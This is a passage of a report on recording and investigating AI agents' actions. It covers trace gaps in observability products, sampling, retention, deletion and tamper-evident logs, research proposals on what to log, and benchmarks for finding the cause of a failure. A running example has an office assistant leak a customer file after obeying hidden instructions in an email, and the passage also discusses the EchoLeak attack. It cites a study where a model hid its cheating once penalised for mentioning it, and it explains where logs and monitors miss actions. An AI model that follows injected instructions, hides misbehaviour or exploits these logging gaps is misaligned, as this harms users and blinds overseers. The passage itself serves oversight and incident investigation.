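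Braintrust fixed this in stages. By July, its documentation page *Anthropic* listed spans for managed agents and sessions in Python, but none in TypeScript or Ruby. A September preview of the documentation added sessions in TypeScript. However, if a program reads a session's events as a live stream, Braintrust records them only if the developer adds a function call. A company that wrote agents in several languages could have a busy dashboard that omitted some of its agents entirely.

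Other products have similar gaps. Sentry's *Anthropic for Deno* lists four functions that Sentry traces by default on Deno, a platform for running JavaScript, and none of them belongs to Managed Agents. A developer, oneryalcin, reported that the observability product Logfire dropped calls to tools on Anthropic's servers, such as web search and code execution, from its traces of Claude agents. If an agent had leaked a customer's name in a search query, the trace would have had no entry for the search.

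A deployer can look for missing calls by comparing its traces with the model provider's bill. If the bill covers ten million tokens and the traces account for seven million, some calls left no record. This check works only if the deployer keeps every trace or knows what share it keeps.

### Sampling at the start and at the end of a run

Busy deployments often keep only a share of their traces to save money. In head sampling, the software randomly decides when a request arrives whether to record the whole trace or none of it. In Sentry's product, a single number sets the share kept. Its example uses 1.0, which keeps every trace, while 0.01 would keep one in a hundred. Head sampling is cheap, but the choice comes before the agent has done anything, so a harmful run has the same chance of being recorded as a harmless one.

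If the software keeps each trace with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that it keeps none of *n* harmful traces is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The table gives the results for three sampling rates.

| Share of traces kept | Chance of losing a single harmful trace | Chance of keeping none of 20 | Average number kept out of 20 | Harmful traces needed for a 95% chance of keeping at least one |
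| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 99% | 82% | 0.2 | 299 |
| 10% | 90% | 12% | 2 | 29 |
| 50% | 50% | About 1 in a million | 10 | 5 |

Sampling was enough for Google's Dapper, but it would usually miss the office assistant's single leak. Even if the deployer had kept 10% of traces, there would have been a 90% chance of losing the one that recorded the leak.

A 10% sampling rate looks better for an attack repeated 20 times, because the deployer would probably keep at least one of the traces. An engineer could use it to work out how the attack succeeded and fix the weakness. But the deployer would keep only about two of the 20 traces, so it couldn't tell from them which other customers' files had been sent out.

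Delayed attacks are even harder to investigate from sampled traces. If the assistant saves a malicious note on Monday and acts on it on Thursday, an investigator needs both traces. At a sampling rate of *p*, the chance of having both is *p* squared, or 1% when the rate is 10%.

Sampling at the end of a run, or tail sampling, allows a better-informed choice because a collector holds all the spans until the run finishes. It then applies rules, such as keeping every trace that contains an error and 1% of the rest. A harmful trace is more likely to be kept only if it matches a rule. All eight of the assistant's spans finished without an error, so the trace of the leak would have only a 1% chance of being kept. A rule that kept every trace with an email to an outside address would keep it, provided the spans included the address.

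The figures in the table don't apply to rules like these. Twenty copies of one attack will probably all match a rule or all miss it, so a deployer could lose the whole set even if its rules catch most kinds of harm. Tail sampling also uses more bandwidth and memory, because the agent has to send every span and the collector has to hold it in memory. If an agent runs for hours, the collector may have to keep or drop the trace before the run ends.

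LangSmith customers can also store every trace for a short time and keep a random share for longer. An investigator who starts work within the short period then has every trace.

### How long the products keep traces

LangSmith's short retention period is 14 days, according to LangChain's *Can I recover deleted traces in LangSmith?*. LangChain's *Data Retention* says the company introduced a 400-day maximum in May 2024 and a month later began offering savings of up to tenfold to customers who chose a shorter period. LangChain cut the maximum to 180 days for new traces on its hosted service from 14 September 2026, slightly less than the six-month minimum that the EU's AI Act sets for some deployers' logs.

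Takeovers may change the terms for customers of other products too. Seven of the 13 tools listed in Agent Security Index's *Agent audit & observability*, including Langfuse and Arize Phoenix, have been taken over or have a takeover pending.

Langfuse lets customers on its higher plans keep data for any period of at least three days (*Data Retention*). Datadog keeps data from its general application tracing for fixed periods (*Data Retention Periods*). Claude Code stores session transcripts on the user's machine, separately from any traces it exports, and deletes the transcripts after 30 days by default.

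| Records | Normal period | Who or what sets it | What lasts longer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LangSmith, hosted service | 14 days, or up to 180 days with extended retention | Customer's administrators, within LangChain's limits | Copies saved in test datasets, some metadata |
| Langfuse, higher plans | Customer's choice, from 3 days | Project owners and administrators | Copies saved in test datasets, audit logs |
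| Datadog application tracing | 15 or 30 days | Customer's plan | Traces that someone has viewed |
| Claude Code transcripts | 30 days | User or administrator | Transcripts on machines where nobody starts the program |
| Traccia | Varies | Billing plan | Human reviews and incident reports |

If the customer learned of the leak five weeks after it happened, Datadog's normal retention periods, LangSmith's base period and Claude Code's default would all have ended. The exceptions in the last column mostly apply to traces that somebody has already selected. An engineer who opens a trace in Datadog preserves it for the life of the account, but nobody would have had a reason to open this one.

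LangSmith's rules are more helpful here. Unless the customer opts out, LangSmith keeps a trace longer when an automatic evaluator scores it or when it matches a rule the customer has written. LangChain reasons that such traces are more interesting than the rest. A deployer that ran an evaluator on every trace could therefore keep the trace containing the leak for up to 180 days, even if the evaluator gave it a perfect score, but would pay the higher price for every trace.

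LangChain's *Data purging compliance* explains that an organisation's administrators can set the retention period for any of its workspaces or turn off extended retention in them. These changes affect only new traces, so shortening the period doesn't erase existing ones. But a single request can delete up to 1,000 chosen traces, or every trace in a workspace with a certain label, such as a customer's ID. LangSmith completes most deletions within six hours, and LangChain's support staff can't restore deleted traces.

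According to Langfuse's *Data Deletion*, deleting traces usually takes 15 minutes, and the product sends no confirmation. Deletion functions have a legitimate use, since privacy laws can require a company to delete a person's data, but an employee could also use them to hide a mistake.

LangChain's *How do I delete traces and runs in LangSmith* points to a script that lets people who run LangSmith on their own servers delete traces directly from the database, without using LangSmith's interface. Langfuse warns customers who host it themselves that old copies of deleted files remain if their storage service keeps earlier versions. These copies make it harder to comply with a deletion request, but they could preserve evidence that an investigation needs.

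When Claude Code deletes old transcripts, it can send the company an event with the retention period and the number of transcripts deleted. An auditor can then at least check that a machine followed the company's policy, although some deletions produce no event, for instance if the session ends before the deletion finishes.

### Hash chains and write-once storage

An auditor who can't rule out deletion or editing needs a tamper-evident record, in which later changes can be detected. The usual building block is a cryptographic hash, a function that turns any text into a short code. Changing one letter of the text changes the code, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second text with the same code. A hash chain applies this to a series of records by including each code in the calculation of the next:

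```
h1 = hash(record 1)
h2 = hash(h1 + record 2)
h3 = hash(h2 + record 3)
```

Suppose the deployer stores the assistant's eight spans in such a chain, and an employee later changes the recipient's address on span G. Span G's code then no longer matches its contents. If the employee corrects that code, span H's code stops matching, and so on to the end of the chain. Removing a span from the middle has the same effect.

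An employee who controls the whole database can alter a record, recalculate every code from that record onward, and produce a chain that looks valid. To make this detectable, the deployer has to regularly give the latest code to someone else, such as an auditor. The recalculated chain then won't match the auditor's copy. Deleting records from the end also leaves a shorter but valid chain, which the auditor can detect using the same copy.

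Write-once storage prevents anyone from changing or deleting a file until a set date. This preserves the original record, whereas a hash chain only reveals tampering. The protection holds only if the storage administrators can't lift the restriction, and it may conflict with a duty to delete personal data. A deployer can use both methods by writing records to write-once storage and giving the hash codes to an outsider.

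Neither method can prove that the record was complete when it entered the store. If the library never produced span G, or a sampling rule dropped the trace, the chain is still valid without it. Claude Code numbers its events in order, which helps a little, because a jump from 41 to 43 suggests that event 42 is missing. But the numbers start again whenever the program restarts, and someone who turned the log off from the beginning would leave no gap in the numbers. Better evidence comes from a system that the agent's software doesn't control. If the company's mail server shows a message to the outside address and the agent's log doesn't, the log is incomplete.

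Few of the products advertise tamper evidence for traces. Agent Security Index describes one that does, Agentmetry. It runs on a developer's machine, records coding agents' tool events in a hash-chained audit trail, and can forward them to a company's security system. LangChain's pages on retention and deletion mention neither hash chains nor write-once storage. A customer could still add both by sending a second copy of its spans from its own collector to locked storage.

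Traccia hashes the input and output of each model decision and exports "evidence packages", which combine policies, run history, incident reports and human reviews in a single file with its own hash. A hash can reveal a change to a file only if the person checking it got the original hash from somewhere the editor couldn't reach. Naik and colleagues describe no outside party who holds the hashes, so their claim that the resulting chain of documents is tamper-proof is too strong. They demonstrate the product on an example loan-approval assistant but don't test whether an administrator could alter a package without detection.

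Traccia also deletes raw traces when the billing plan's retention period ends, though it keeps the reviews and incident reports. An auditor who arrives later might have a hash of the assistant's output, which would be useful only if someone had kept a copy of the output elsewhere.

### The case for recording less

Fuller records can expose private information about people who never used the agent. When the Office add-in works in Outlook, its traces can contain other people's emails, addresses, meeting titles and free times. They can also contain unsent emails, because the add-in records a tool's input when the tool starts. If the assistant drafts a message about a colleague's illness and an employee discards it, the draft may remain in the trace store.

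Traces also contain secrets, such as passwords and access keys that developers put in commands or that an agent may read from files. Anthropic therefore advises administrators to turn on tool details only if their collector is approved to hold such material. Some trace stores have been poorly protected. Agent Security Index reports that version 21 of Arize Phoenix, which customers can host themselves, was the first to require a login by default for connections from other machines. It was released on 30 October 2026. Before that, anyone who could reach an installation with the default settings could presumably read its traces.

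Masking is the most common way to keep sensitive data out of traces. Traccia can search for patterns such as email addresses and replace them before the data leaves the application. Braintrust lets developers run their own redaction code on traces from coding agents before the traces leave their machines. If that code fails, Braintrust withholds the affected spans, which protects secrets but means that a bug in the redaction code leaves a gap in the record.

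Masking can also be incomplete. When prompt capture is on, Claude Code puts the text of a prompt in two fields of the same event, so a masking rule that covers only one leaves the text readable in the other.

Masking can also remove the evidence itself, which is a bigger problem for investigators. If a rule had replaced every email address in the assistant's trace with a marker, the trace would not show that the file had gone outside the company. A deployer can reduce this loss by replacing each address with a code that is always the same for that address. Anthropic does this with the names of third-party plugins in Claude Code, so that a company can count the different plugins in use without recording their names. An investigator who suspected a particular recipient could calculate the code for that address and search for it. The deployer would have to use a secret key in the calculation,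 because otherwise anyone with the traces could test likely addresses in the same way.

Claude Code also supports the separate storage that OpenTelemetry recommends. It can save requests and responses to files and put only the files' location in the log event. A company could encrypt the files and give the key to its security team. But the files start out on the machine that runs the agent, where somebody with access could delete them before the company collected them.

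When the Office add-in sends its records to the customer's own collector, the customer decides how to encrypt them, how long to keep them and who may read them, and no observability vendor needs to hold a copy. This addresses much of the privacy concern about outside vendors and lets the customer keep records longer than LangSmith or Datadog would. But the company that runs the agent may then hold the only full copy of the evidence about its own conduct. An outside auditor would have to trust that the company had deleted nothing, unless the collector also sent hashes or a second copy to someone else.

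## What oversight researchers say should be recorded

Engineers mostly want traces so they can find out why a run was slow, costly or wrong. Researchers who study the oversight of AI agents start from the harm an agent might do and ask what someone would need to know to prevent or explain it. Three papers published since 2024 answer that question, each in more detail than the last.

### Identifiers, live monitoring and activity logs

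In *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) based their proposed measures on the risks that agents pose. They were concerned about people who use agents to do harm, institutions that rely on agents too heavily, agents that interact with or create other agents, and damage that appears slowly or is spread thinly. One of their examples is an agent that screens job applicants, interviews them and later assesses the people it hired. Any bias could become entrenched before anyone noticed it, and the worst effects might be visible only across many employers. They argue that societies need to know who uses agents, and where, why and how, to manage such risks.

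Some oversight researchers propose three kinds of measure. One is an agent identifier, which lets a website, bank or person know that they are dealing with an agent, and perhaps which one. The identifier could be a line in the header of a request to another company's software. It can also link to an "agent card" that lists the agent's goal, permissions, tools, user and developers. If the office assistant's outgoing email had included an identifier, the recipient's mail server would hold evidence that an agent sent it, even if the deployer had no trace.

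Real-time monitoring runs automated checks while the agent is working. It suits clear rules, such as a ban on certain tools or a spending cap, and a deployer can hold a suspicious action until the user approves it. It doesn't require storing the agent's inputs and outputs, which Chan and colleagues count as an advantage for privacy. Some cloud companies already offered business customers language models with abuse monitoring but no logging. Without stored records, however, an investigator would have nothing to examine if the monitor missed an attack.

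Chan and colleagues want both deployers and tool providers to keep activity logs, which record an agent's inputs and outputs, because the two see different things. A deployer's log shows how the result of a tool call affected the agent's later behaviour, while a tool provider's log shows what the call did inside the tool. They also point out that some logs would have to outlast the agent. If a company replaces its hiring agent with a new one that has the same instructions and memory, an investigator may need to treat the two agents' logs as one.

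The scheme works best when a company runs the agent as a service and can see all its inputs and outputs. No company has that view when someone downloads a model and runs it privately. The authors suggest that tool providers could then refuse agents without identifiers, and that companies renting out computing power could ask large customers for proof that they have similar measures. They don't urge anyone to adopt the measures immediately, partly because a few computing companies could then watch a great deal of private activity.

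### Working back from the causes of an incident

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, derived a more specific list by asking what could have caused an incident and which record would test each possible cause. They borrowed the approach from fields such as aviation, where investigators trace an accident from the crew's errors back through supervision to the organisation's practices.

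The researchers divide causes into three groups. System factors are the agent's training, its standing instructions and the code around the model, which are the same wherever the agent runs. Contextual factors are specific to the task, such as a vague request, excessive access or a web page with hidden instructions. Cognitive errors are failures to notice, understand, decide or act properly. The researchers use that term for observable behaviour and don't assume that agents think as people do.

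Applied to the office assistant, the three groups suggest different explanations for the same leak:

| Group | Possible cause of the leak | Record that would test it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| System | The software around the model didn't filter hidden instructions | Logs of the filter's inputs and outputs, and a history of changes to it |
| Contextual | An outsider could put text in front of an assistant that had access to customer files | The supplier's email, and the list of tools and permissions |
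| Cognitive | The model treated the email's instructions as the employee's | Reasoning text, replies and tool requests |

Each explanation leads to a different fix. A better filter wouldn't help much if the mistake was giving an email assistant access to every customer file.

Ezell and colleagues tried the method on EchoLeak, the flaw that Aim Security found in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Public information showed that Copilot could read a malicious email and that its defences didn't stop the attack. It didn't show whether the model had mistaken the hidden commands for the user's request, or had recognised them as foreign and followed them anyway. Ezell and colleagues say an investigator would need the email, the intermediate prompts, the outputs, the reasoning text, and documentation of Microsoft's defences before and after the repair. Nobody outside Microsoft had these records, so the case couldn't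 show whether they would have answered the question.

The paper says a company's incident report should include redacted logs, the exact model version and basic facts about the tools. In case an investigator asks, the company should also keep the complete inputs and outputs of the model and every other component. It should keep details of each tool's state, such as the contents of a shopping basket, from before, during and after the agent used it.

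Even complete activity logs can lack some of these details. For example, a browsing agent's log may consist of screenshots, which wouldn't show that the user had accepted a website's data policy in an earlier session.

Ezell and colleagues also want investigators to be able to rerun an incident, which requires the same model version, the same settings and sometimes access to the model's internals. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) argues that investigators must be able to establish the state of the system at the time of the incident, and suggests formal attestation of the model's version. A trace normally includes a model name, but the deployer's own software wrote it, so it is weak evidence if the deployer is under suspicion.

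### What security experts added

Both of those papers are mainly about harm in general. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) lists 17 elements that a report should contain when somebody has attacked an agent, several of which go beyond the 2025 paper. Two of its 25 authors acted as editors and drew on the other 23, who are experts from universities, standards work and companies such as Microsoft, IBM and Snyk.

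The list includes everything the agent read from or wrote to its memory, because an attacker can plant an instruction there for later use. It also includes the source and version of each item of outside data. If a source has no version numbers, or the agent can change it, the list includes the full text.

Oversight researchers also say that, for each tool call, an investigator should be able to tell whether the agent used an employee's access or its own account, and trace the request back through any other agents to whoever first made it. They also want messages between agents recorded, because a fault can arise from how agents interact even when each works as intended, and no single agent's log would reveal it.

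The most useful idea in the paper may be that a record should cover both what an agent could do and what it did. The paper applies this to tools, to the arrangement of agents and to autonomy, and compares it to Android apps, which often ask for more permissions than they use. For the office assistant, the trace would look the same whether the deployer had carelessly let it email outsiders without approval or had required approval and the safeguard failed. Also recording what the assistant was allowed to do would help establish who was at fault.

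The list from Pustozerova and colleagues includes the authentication tokens an agent used, which are the digital keys that give it access to other systems. These tokens need more care than the list gives them. Recording a keyed hash of each token instead would let an investigator match it to an account without storing working keys in the log.

Other recent proposals overlap heavily with these lists, but assign responsibilities differently or add a few events. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) asks developers to build logs that include plans the agent rejected, and deployers to protect those logs from tampering. It makes whoever runs the coordinating software responsible for keeping records consistent when several agents work together. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) adds refused requests, access to credentials and the installation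 of new skills (packaged instructions or code that extend an agent). It warns that most agents write to a simple log file that a malicious skill could overwrite.

### The same gaps in research loggers

Vendors might leave these things out because customers don't pay for them. Researchers who design logging methods don't have that pressure, and Wang, Sun and colleagues compared 16 such methods in their survey of 90 studies of agent logs. They searched academic libraries and major conferences, found 117 candidates, removed those that didn't fit their criteria and added some recent papers by hand.

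They compared the 16 methods on ten criteria. Three concern where a method observes the agent: over a whole run, at individual calls to models and tools, or in exchanges between agents and components. Five concern what it records: the agents' identities and changing state, inputs and results, measurements such as time and cost, reasoning, and permissions. The last two concern whether the method works inside the agent's software or at a boundary.

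Most of the methods record individual calls well. They record links between agents less consistently, because a logger has to store who took part in an exchange and how they were related, as well as what happened at each end. Even fewer methods record reasoning or permissions. Wang and colleagues explain that a logger can observe a tool call directly, but can record a reason or a permission only if other software exposes it.

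*AgentTrace* (AlSayyad, Huang and Pal, 2026) describes a logger that wraps an agent's methods so that every call produces an entry, with a separate category for the agent's reasoning. If the model's reply contains a marked section of reasoning, the logger extracts and stores it. Otherwise, the reply passes through and the category stays empty. Although this logger was built specifically to capture reasoning, it depends on the model provider for that reasoning as much as a commercial product does.

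The survey left out industrial documentation, so it didn't assess products such as LangSmith. It also rates each method only yes or no on each criterion, which doesn't show how complete the records are. But it found gaps in academic loggers too, so commercial neglect is unlikely to explain all of them.

Later analysis can't reliably recover reasons that were never recorded. Wang and colleagues note that software can only infer a missing reason from the surrounding steps. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) likewise argues that an agent's reasoning can't in general be rebuilt faithfully from its saved state.

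### Why a trace can't show whose authority an agent used

*Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (Mishra and Sharad, 2026) gives a formal version of this argument for delegation. It defines a delegation as a lasting grant of authority from a person or service to an agent. A delegation may cover many traces, and one trace may contain actions under several delegations.

Suppose the employee had given the office assistant two standing tasks, answering email and preparing a weekly report on customers, both of which allowed it to open customer files and send messages. The log contains six actions from that morning, each with a time, a tool and a trace identifier, but does not record which task each action served. An investigator could assign the actions to the tasks by trace or by tool, and either answer would fit the log. If each action could have served either task, there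 are 2^6 = 64 possible assignments, and the log would be identical under all of them.

The proof is short because it assumes that no field reveals the delegation, though in practice the text of the conversation may reveal it. The proof still shows that more spans or better parent links wouldn't record who had authorised a step, because parent links record only which step led to which.

A session identifier doesn't solve the problem either. An agent that retries a task may start several sessions for one delegation, and a group of agents may produce sessions that aren't linked to each other. A single identifier also can't show that one agent passed part of its authority to another.

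Mishra and Sharad instead propose a gateway between agents and tools that attaches the delegation to every action as it happens. It reduces each tool's operations to a few common verbs, such as read, write and share, so an investigator could search for every file that any agent shared under one employee's instruction. The gateway wouldn't show whether the employee wanted the action. Mishra and Sharad acknowledge that the leaked file would still appear under the email task. They work for Splunk, Cisco's monitoring business, which has a commercial interest in such records, but the proof doesn't depend on their design.

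According to *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), the systems an agent uses often log its requests in the same way as actions by the user it works for. If the office assistant used the employee's email account, the mail server's log might show the employee as the sender of the customer's file. The paper proposes a credential that names both the person and the agent, so that the receiving system can log the two separately.

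### The requirements compared with the products

The table compares the researchers' main requirements with OpenTelemetry's conventions and the products described so far. "Usually on" means a normal setup records the item, and "optional" means someone has to change a setting to record it. "No standard field" means the conventions had no place for the item in April 2026, so a product or developer would have to add one.

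| Requirement | What it would reveal | Common products | Who else might hold it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Messages and outside text the agent read | What prompted each action | Optional in the standard, on by default in some products | Model provider, the system the text came from |
| Tool inputs and results | Which file the agent sent, and to whom | Tool names usually on, contents optional | Tool provider |
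| Reasoning text | The model's stated reason for acting | Optional, if the model provider returns it | Model provider |
| Model version and settings | Whether an update changed the agent's behaviour | Usually on | Model provider |
| Standing instructions and their history | Whether the deployer's own wording contributed | Instructions optional, no history | Deployer's code archive |
| Tools the agent could have used | Whether it had more access than it needed | Optional | Deployer's settings |
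| Memory reads and writes | Whether an earlier task planted an instruction | No standard field, but calls to a memory tool appear | Database that stores the memory |
| Source and version of outside data | Whether someone altered a document | Document identifiers optional, no version required | Document store |
| Autonomy by design | Which actions should have needed approval | No standard field | Deployer's policies |
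| Approvals in practice | Whether a person allowed the action | No standard field, though Claude Code records permission decisions | Approval system |
| User, and account behind each tool call | Who asked, and whose access the agent used | No standard field, though some products accept a user ID | Login system, tool provider |
| Chain of delegation | Which task and authority covered the action | Some subagent runs appear, but no standard field for authority | Tool gateway |
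| Messages between agents | How a false claim or malicious instruction spread | Optional, and some connections miss subagents | Other agents' deployers |
| Effects on the operating system | What a script did after the agent started it | No, unless the script adds its own spans | Security software on the machine |
| State of a tool before and after | What the action changed | No standard field | Tool provider |
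| Identifier visible to outsiders | That an agent acted, and which one | Name and ID appear in the deployer's trace only | Tool provider, if the request includes it |

The draft standard is still growing. Greptime (2026), a database company, lists counts of reasoning tokens among the recent additions. *The Two-Ledger Model* (2026), a November paper on the cost of agents, reports that the standard now also covers workflows and MCP, a common protocol for connecting agents to tools.

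Turning on the content settings would fill in much of the table, including nearly everything an investigator would need to explain the office assistant's leak. It is the easiest improvement and should come first. Most products can already handle the text if they receive it. Arize, for example, says its AX product converts messages and tool inputs and outputs from OpenTelemetry's format into its own.

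No content setting reliably supplies the items that have no standard field. A deployer can easily add some of them, such as an employee number, but delegation is much harder to record because every agent and tool along the way has to pass the information on. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) proposes passing this information along through OpenTelemetry's existing mechanism for attaching data to a request. Mishra and Sharad argue, in effect, that carrying an identifier isn't enough. Someone must also decide who may issue one and how to interpret an action without one, since a missing identifier could mean that nobody delegated the action or that the record is incomplete.

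Even when a field exists, its definition may be too vague. OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* defines the agent ID as the agent's unique identifier, which leaves open whether two running copies of the same assistant should share one. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends a separate ID for each running copy, so that an investigator can tell, for example, which of ten identical assistants sent a file.

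Recording an agent's memory may require changes to the agent itself. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) warns that the memory systems agents use today may not support tracing or investigation. If a memory system overwrites a note whenever the agent revises it, adding a field to the trace would help only if the software also saved the old version.

Other requirements depend on records outside the agent. A deployer can collect data from its own mail server, document store and security software, and then has to match it to the trace. It can't collect data from an outsider's systems. Once the customer's file had reached the outside address, only the people running that address's mail server, who might include the attacker, could find out whether anyone had opened it.

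The model provider controls the remaining items, which are the full reasoning text and access to an old model version for a rerun. A deployer could negotiate for both in its contract, but it can't get them by switching observability products.

### How far to trust the requirements

The three main papers agree on a good deal, but they aren't independent. Chan and Ezell both worked on the first two, and Pustozerova and colleagues compare their own list directly with the second. The survey by Wang and colleagues comes from a different group, but it covers what loggers record rather than what investigators need.

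The 23 experts gave input on their own fields, and the paper states that "authorship does not imply endorsement of every sub-section". It leaves open which elements should be mandatory, how long before and after an incident a log should run, and how to keep the burden of paperwork from causing failures of its own. Ezell and colleagues say their list of causes is also incomplete, particularly for specialised fields.

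None of the three papers tests whether the recommended records help people find causes faster or more accurately. The case for recording some items is still strong. For example, nobody can identify who received a file without a record of the address, either in the trace or in a mail server. Reasoning text is less certain to be useful. Ezell and colleagues value it for testing all three groups of causes, but they also cite evidence that a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect how it reached its answer. In another study they cite, penalising a model for writing about cheating led it to hide the cheating.

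The most serious objection is that full logging conflicts with data minimisation, the privacy-law principle that an organisation should collect only the personal data it needs. The logs of an agent that reads email, books travel and answers messages are close to a diary of its user. Chan and colleagues accept that governments or deployers could use such logs for unjustified surveillance. Replacing names with codes helps only partly. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* notes that attackers can sometimes still work out who the data describes.

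Researchers mainly propose matching the logging to the risk. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping complete logs for a standard period, and for longer when an agent has powerful tools or handles sensitive tasks. This is sensible, but it may not reduce the amount of data much, because many companies want assistants that can access email and customer files, and such assistants would surely count as risky.

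Restricting who can read the logs looks more promising. Chan and colleagues distinguish summaries, records without names and fully identifiable records, and would give each reader only as much detail as a legitimate purpose requires. An auditor could start with statistics and ask for one employee's log only after showing a compelling reason. Pustozerova and colleagues similarly separate the evidence a company keeps from the part it discloses, partly because an attacker might cause an incident just to force the company to publish confidential details in its report.

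Even with restricted access, somebody could steal the large store of private data, so it helps to know which records investigators can do without. Wang and colleagues propose an experiment in which researchers would remove one kind of record at a time from the same set of incidents and check whether analysts still reached the right conclusion. If analysts did equally well without the reasoning text, for example, a deployer would have a good reason not to store it for investigations.

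## Experiments on finding the cause of a failure from a trace

Even with every field recorded, every trace kept and the records protected from tampering, an investigator would still have to work out what went wrong, a task researchers call failure attribution. In most of their experiments, a language model called a judge reads the trace of a failed run and identifies the agent responsible, the decisive step and sometimes the kind of error. The researchers then compare its answer with a label.

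### What counts as the decisive step

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* by Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) gives the usual definition of the decisive step, which is the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed, allowing later steps to change in response. Let Z(τ) be 1 if a run τ failed and 0 if it succeeded, and let τ′ be the same run with one action corrected. The original action was a decisive error if Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0.

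In the office assistant's trace, this definition points to span D, where the model asked to open the customer's file. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead defines the cause as the step at which failure became inevitable. The assistant could still have declined to send the file after opening it, so this second definition points to span F, where the model asked to send the email. If the deployer had a filter meant to stop such emails, the second definition would point to the filter's failure to catch this one. An investigator who reports a single cause needs to say which definition applies, because each one suggests a different repair.

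### The benchmarks and their labels

Zhang and colleagues built the first widely used benchmark, Who&When, from 184 failed runs by 127 systems of cooperating agents. Three experts spent 84 hours labelling the runs. They marked 15% to 30% of their first labels as uncertain and settled those by discussion.

*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) used 148 traces in OpenTelemetry's format, so its material is closer to what commercial products store. Four annotators with software experience marked 841 errors. Reviewers later checked 63 of the traces and changed about 5% of the spans. This is a weak test of agreement, because reviewers who start from someone else's label will probably agree with it more often than if they had labelled the trace from scratch.

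Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRx*, labelled 170 failed runs from 11 settings, including retail customer service and repairs to cloud systems. Three people independently labelled 30 of the runs, with a mean kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. For TraceElephant, a benchmark of 220 failed runs, Chen and colleagues measured agreement between experts with alpha, a similar measure. The experts' first labels scored 0.72 for which agent caused the failure and 0.64 for which step did. So even experts with the full trace often disagree about the step, and *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that some recent work accepts several defensible answers for one failure.

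Who&When Pro avoids the problem of human labels by injecting an error at a known step. *CatchBench* (2026) reports that Who&When Pro contains 12,326 runs. However, the injection can leave clues to the error's location. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found that runs by one text-game agent contained no reasoning after the injected error. In those runs, picking the last step with any reasoning found the error 99.7% of the time, without any understanding of the failure.

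### Where the scores stand

The first methods tested on Who&When, in May 2025, identified the right agent in at most 53.5% of runs and the exact step in at most 14.2%. In August 2026, *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* raised these figures to 72.3% and 50.0%. In October, *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) matched the 72.3% for agents and reached 52.7% for steps.

| Benchmark | Traces | Labels | Agreement | Exact step found | Score from |
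| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who&When | 184 | Three experts | 15–30% of first labels uncertain | 52.7% | Deng and colleagues |
| TRAIL | 148 | Four annotators | Reviewers changed about 5% of spans | 11% with 2025 models, for place and type together | Deshpande and colleagues |
| AgentRx | 170 | Three annotators | Kappa 0.89 | 36–83%, depending on the setting | Barke and colleagues |
| TraceElephant | 220 | Experts in several rounds | Alpha 0.72 for agent, 0.64 for step | 33.3% | Chen and colleagues |
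| Who&When Pro | 12,326 | Known from the injection | Not applicable | 80.3% on 300 text runs | Deng and colleagues |

The range for AgentRx is wide partly because the runs differ in length. The 83% comes from cloud repairs with a median of three steps, and the 36% from web and file tasks with a median of 33.

TRAIL's 11% is out of date, but later scores are hard to compare with it because papers define the measure differently. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) measures the share of labelled errors that a judge finds, while *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026) measures the share of the errors a judge reports that are correct. If a trace had ten labelled errors and a judge correctly reported one and nothing else, it would score 10% on the first measure and 100% on the second.

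Identifying the agent responsible for a failure is much easier than identifying the step where it went wrong. On the longer Who&When runs, *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) reports that the older model GPT-4o named the right agent in 59.8% of cases and the right step in 6.9%. An investigator who saw only which agent the model named might trust a diagnosis based on the wrong step.

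With its best model, Deng and colleagues' method came within three steps of the labelled step in 71.7% of Who&When runs. Simply giving a model the whole trace did almost as well, at 61% to 73% depending on the model. Many of these runs have ten steps or fewer, so coming within three steps is fairly easy, but in a long trace a judge's near miss could still show a person where to start reading.

Results conflict on whether the kind of error is easier to identify than its location. *VERSE* (2026), which tested 1,354 failed runs with one injected fault each, found that a judge could identify the kind of failure far more reliably than its location. On Who&When Pro, Deng and colleagues found the step in up to 80.3% of runs but the kind of error in at most 41.0%. The two tests used different faults, and the marks left by injection may have made the steps in Who&When Pro easier to find. *VERSE* also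 found the judge's stated confidence informative. Diagnoses with a confidence above 0.85, which covered 45% of the runs, were right 95% of the time.

### From reading a trace to checking it

The simplest method is to give a judge the whole trace and ask for the decisive step. Zhang and colleagues found that this worked best for identifying the agent responsible, because the judge could compare all the agents' behaviour, but it often missed the exact step. On the shorter runs, it found the step less often than random guessing did. Long traces may not fit in a model's context window. TRAIL's research traces averaged about 290,000 tokens, and the longest had 7.5 million.

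A judge can also read one step at a time and stop at the first mistake. This focuses the judge on a small amount of text, but it may stop at an error that the agent later repaired. On Who&When's longer runs, this method also used about five times as many tokens as reading the whole trace once.

Searching by halves takes fewer decisions than checking every step. The judge decides whether the error is in the first or second half of the trace, then divides that half again until one step remains. A run of 128 steps needs seven decisions, and a mistake in any of them leads to the wrong step. If each decision had a 90% chance of being right, independently of the others, all seven would be right only 48% of the time.

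Deng and colleagues reran these methods on three 2026 models. The models found the exact step that caused the failure in 15% to 18% of Who&When runs when they read the whole trace, 22% to 27% when they read it step by step, and 32% to 38% when they used binary search. Better models have helped, but much of the progress since 2025 has come from giving the judge more structure.

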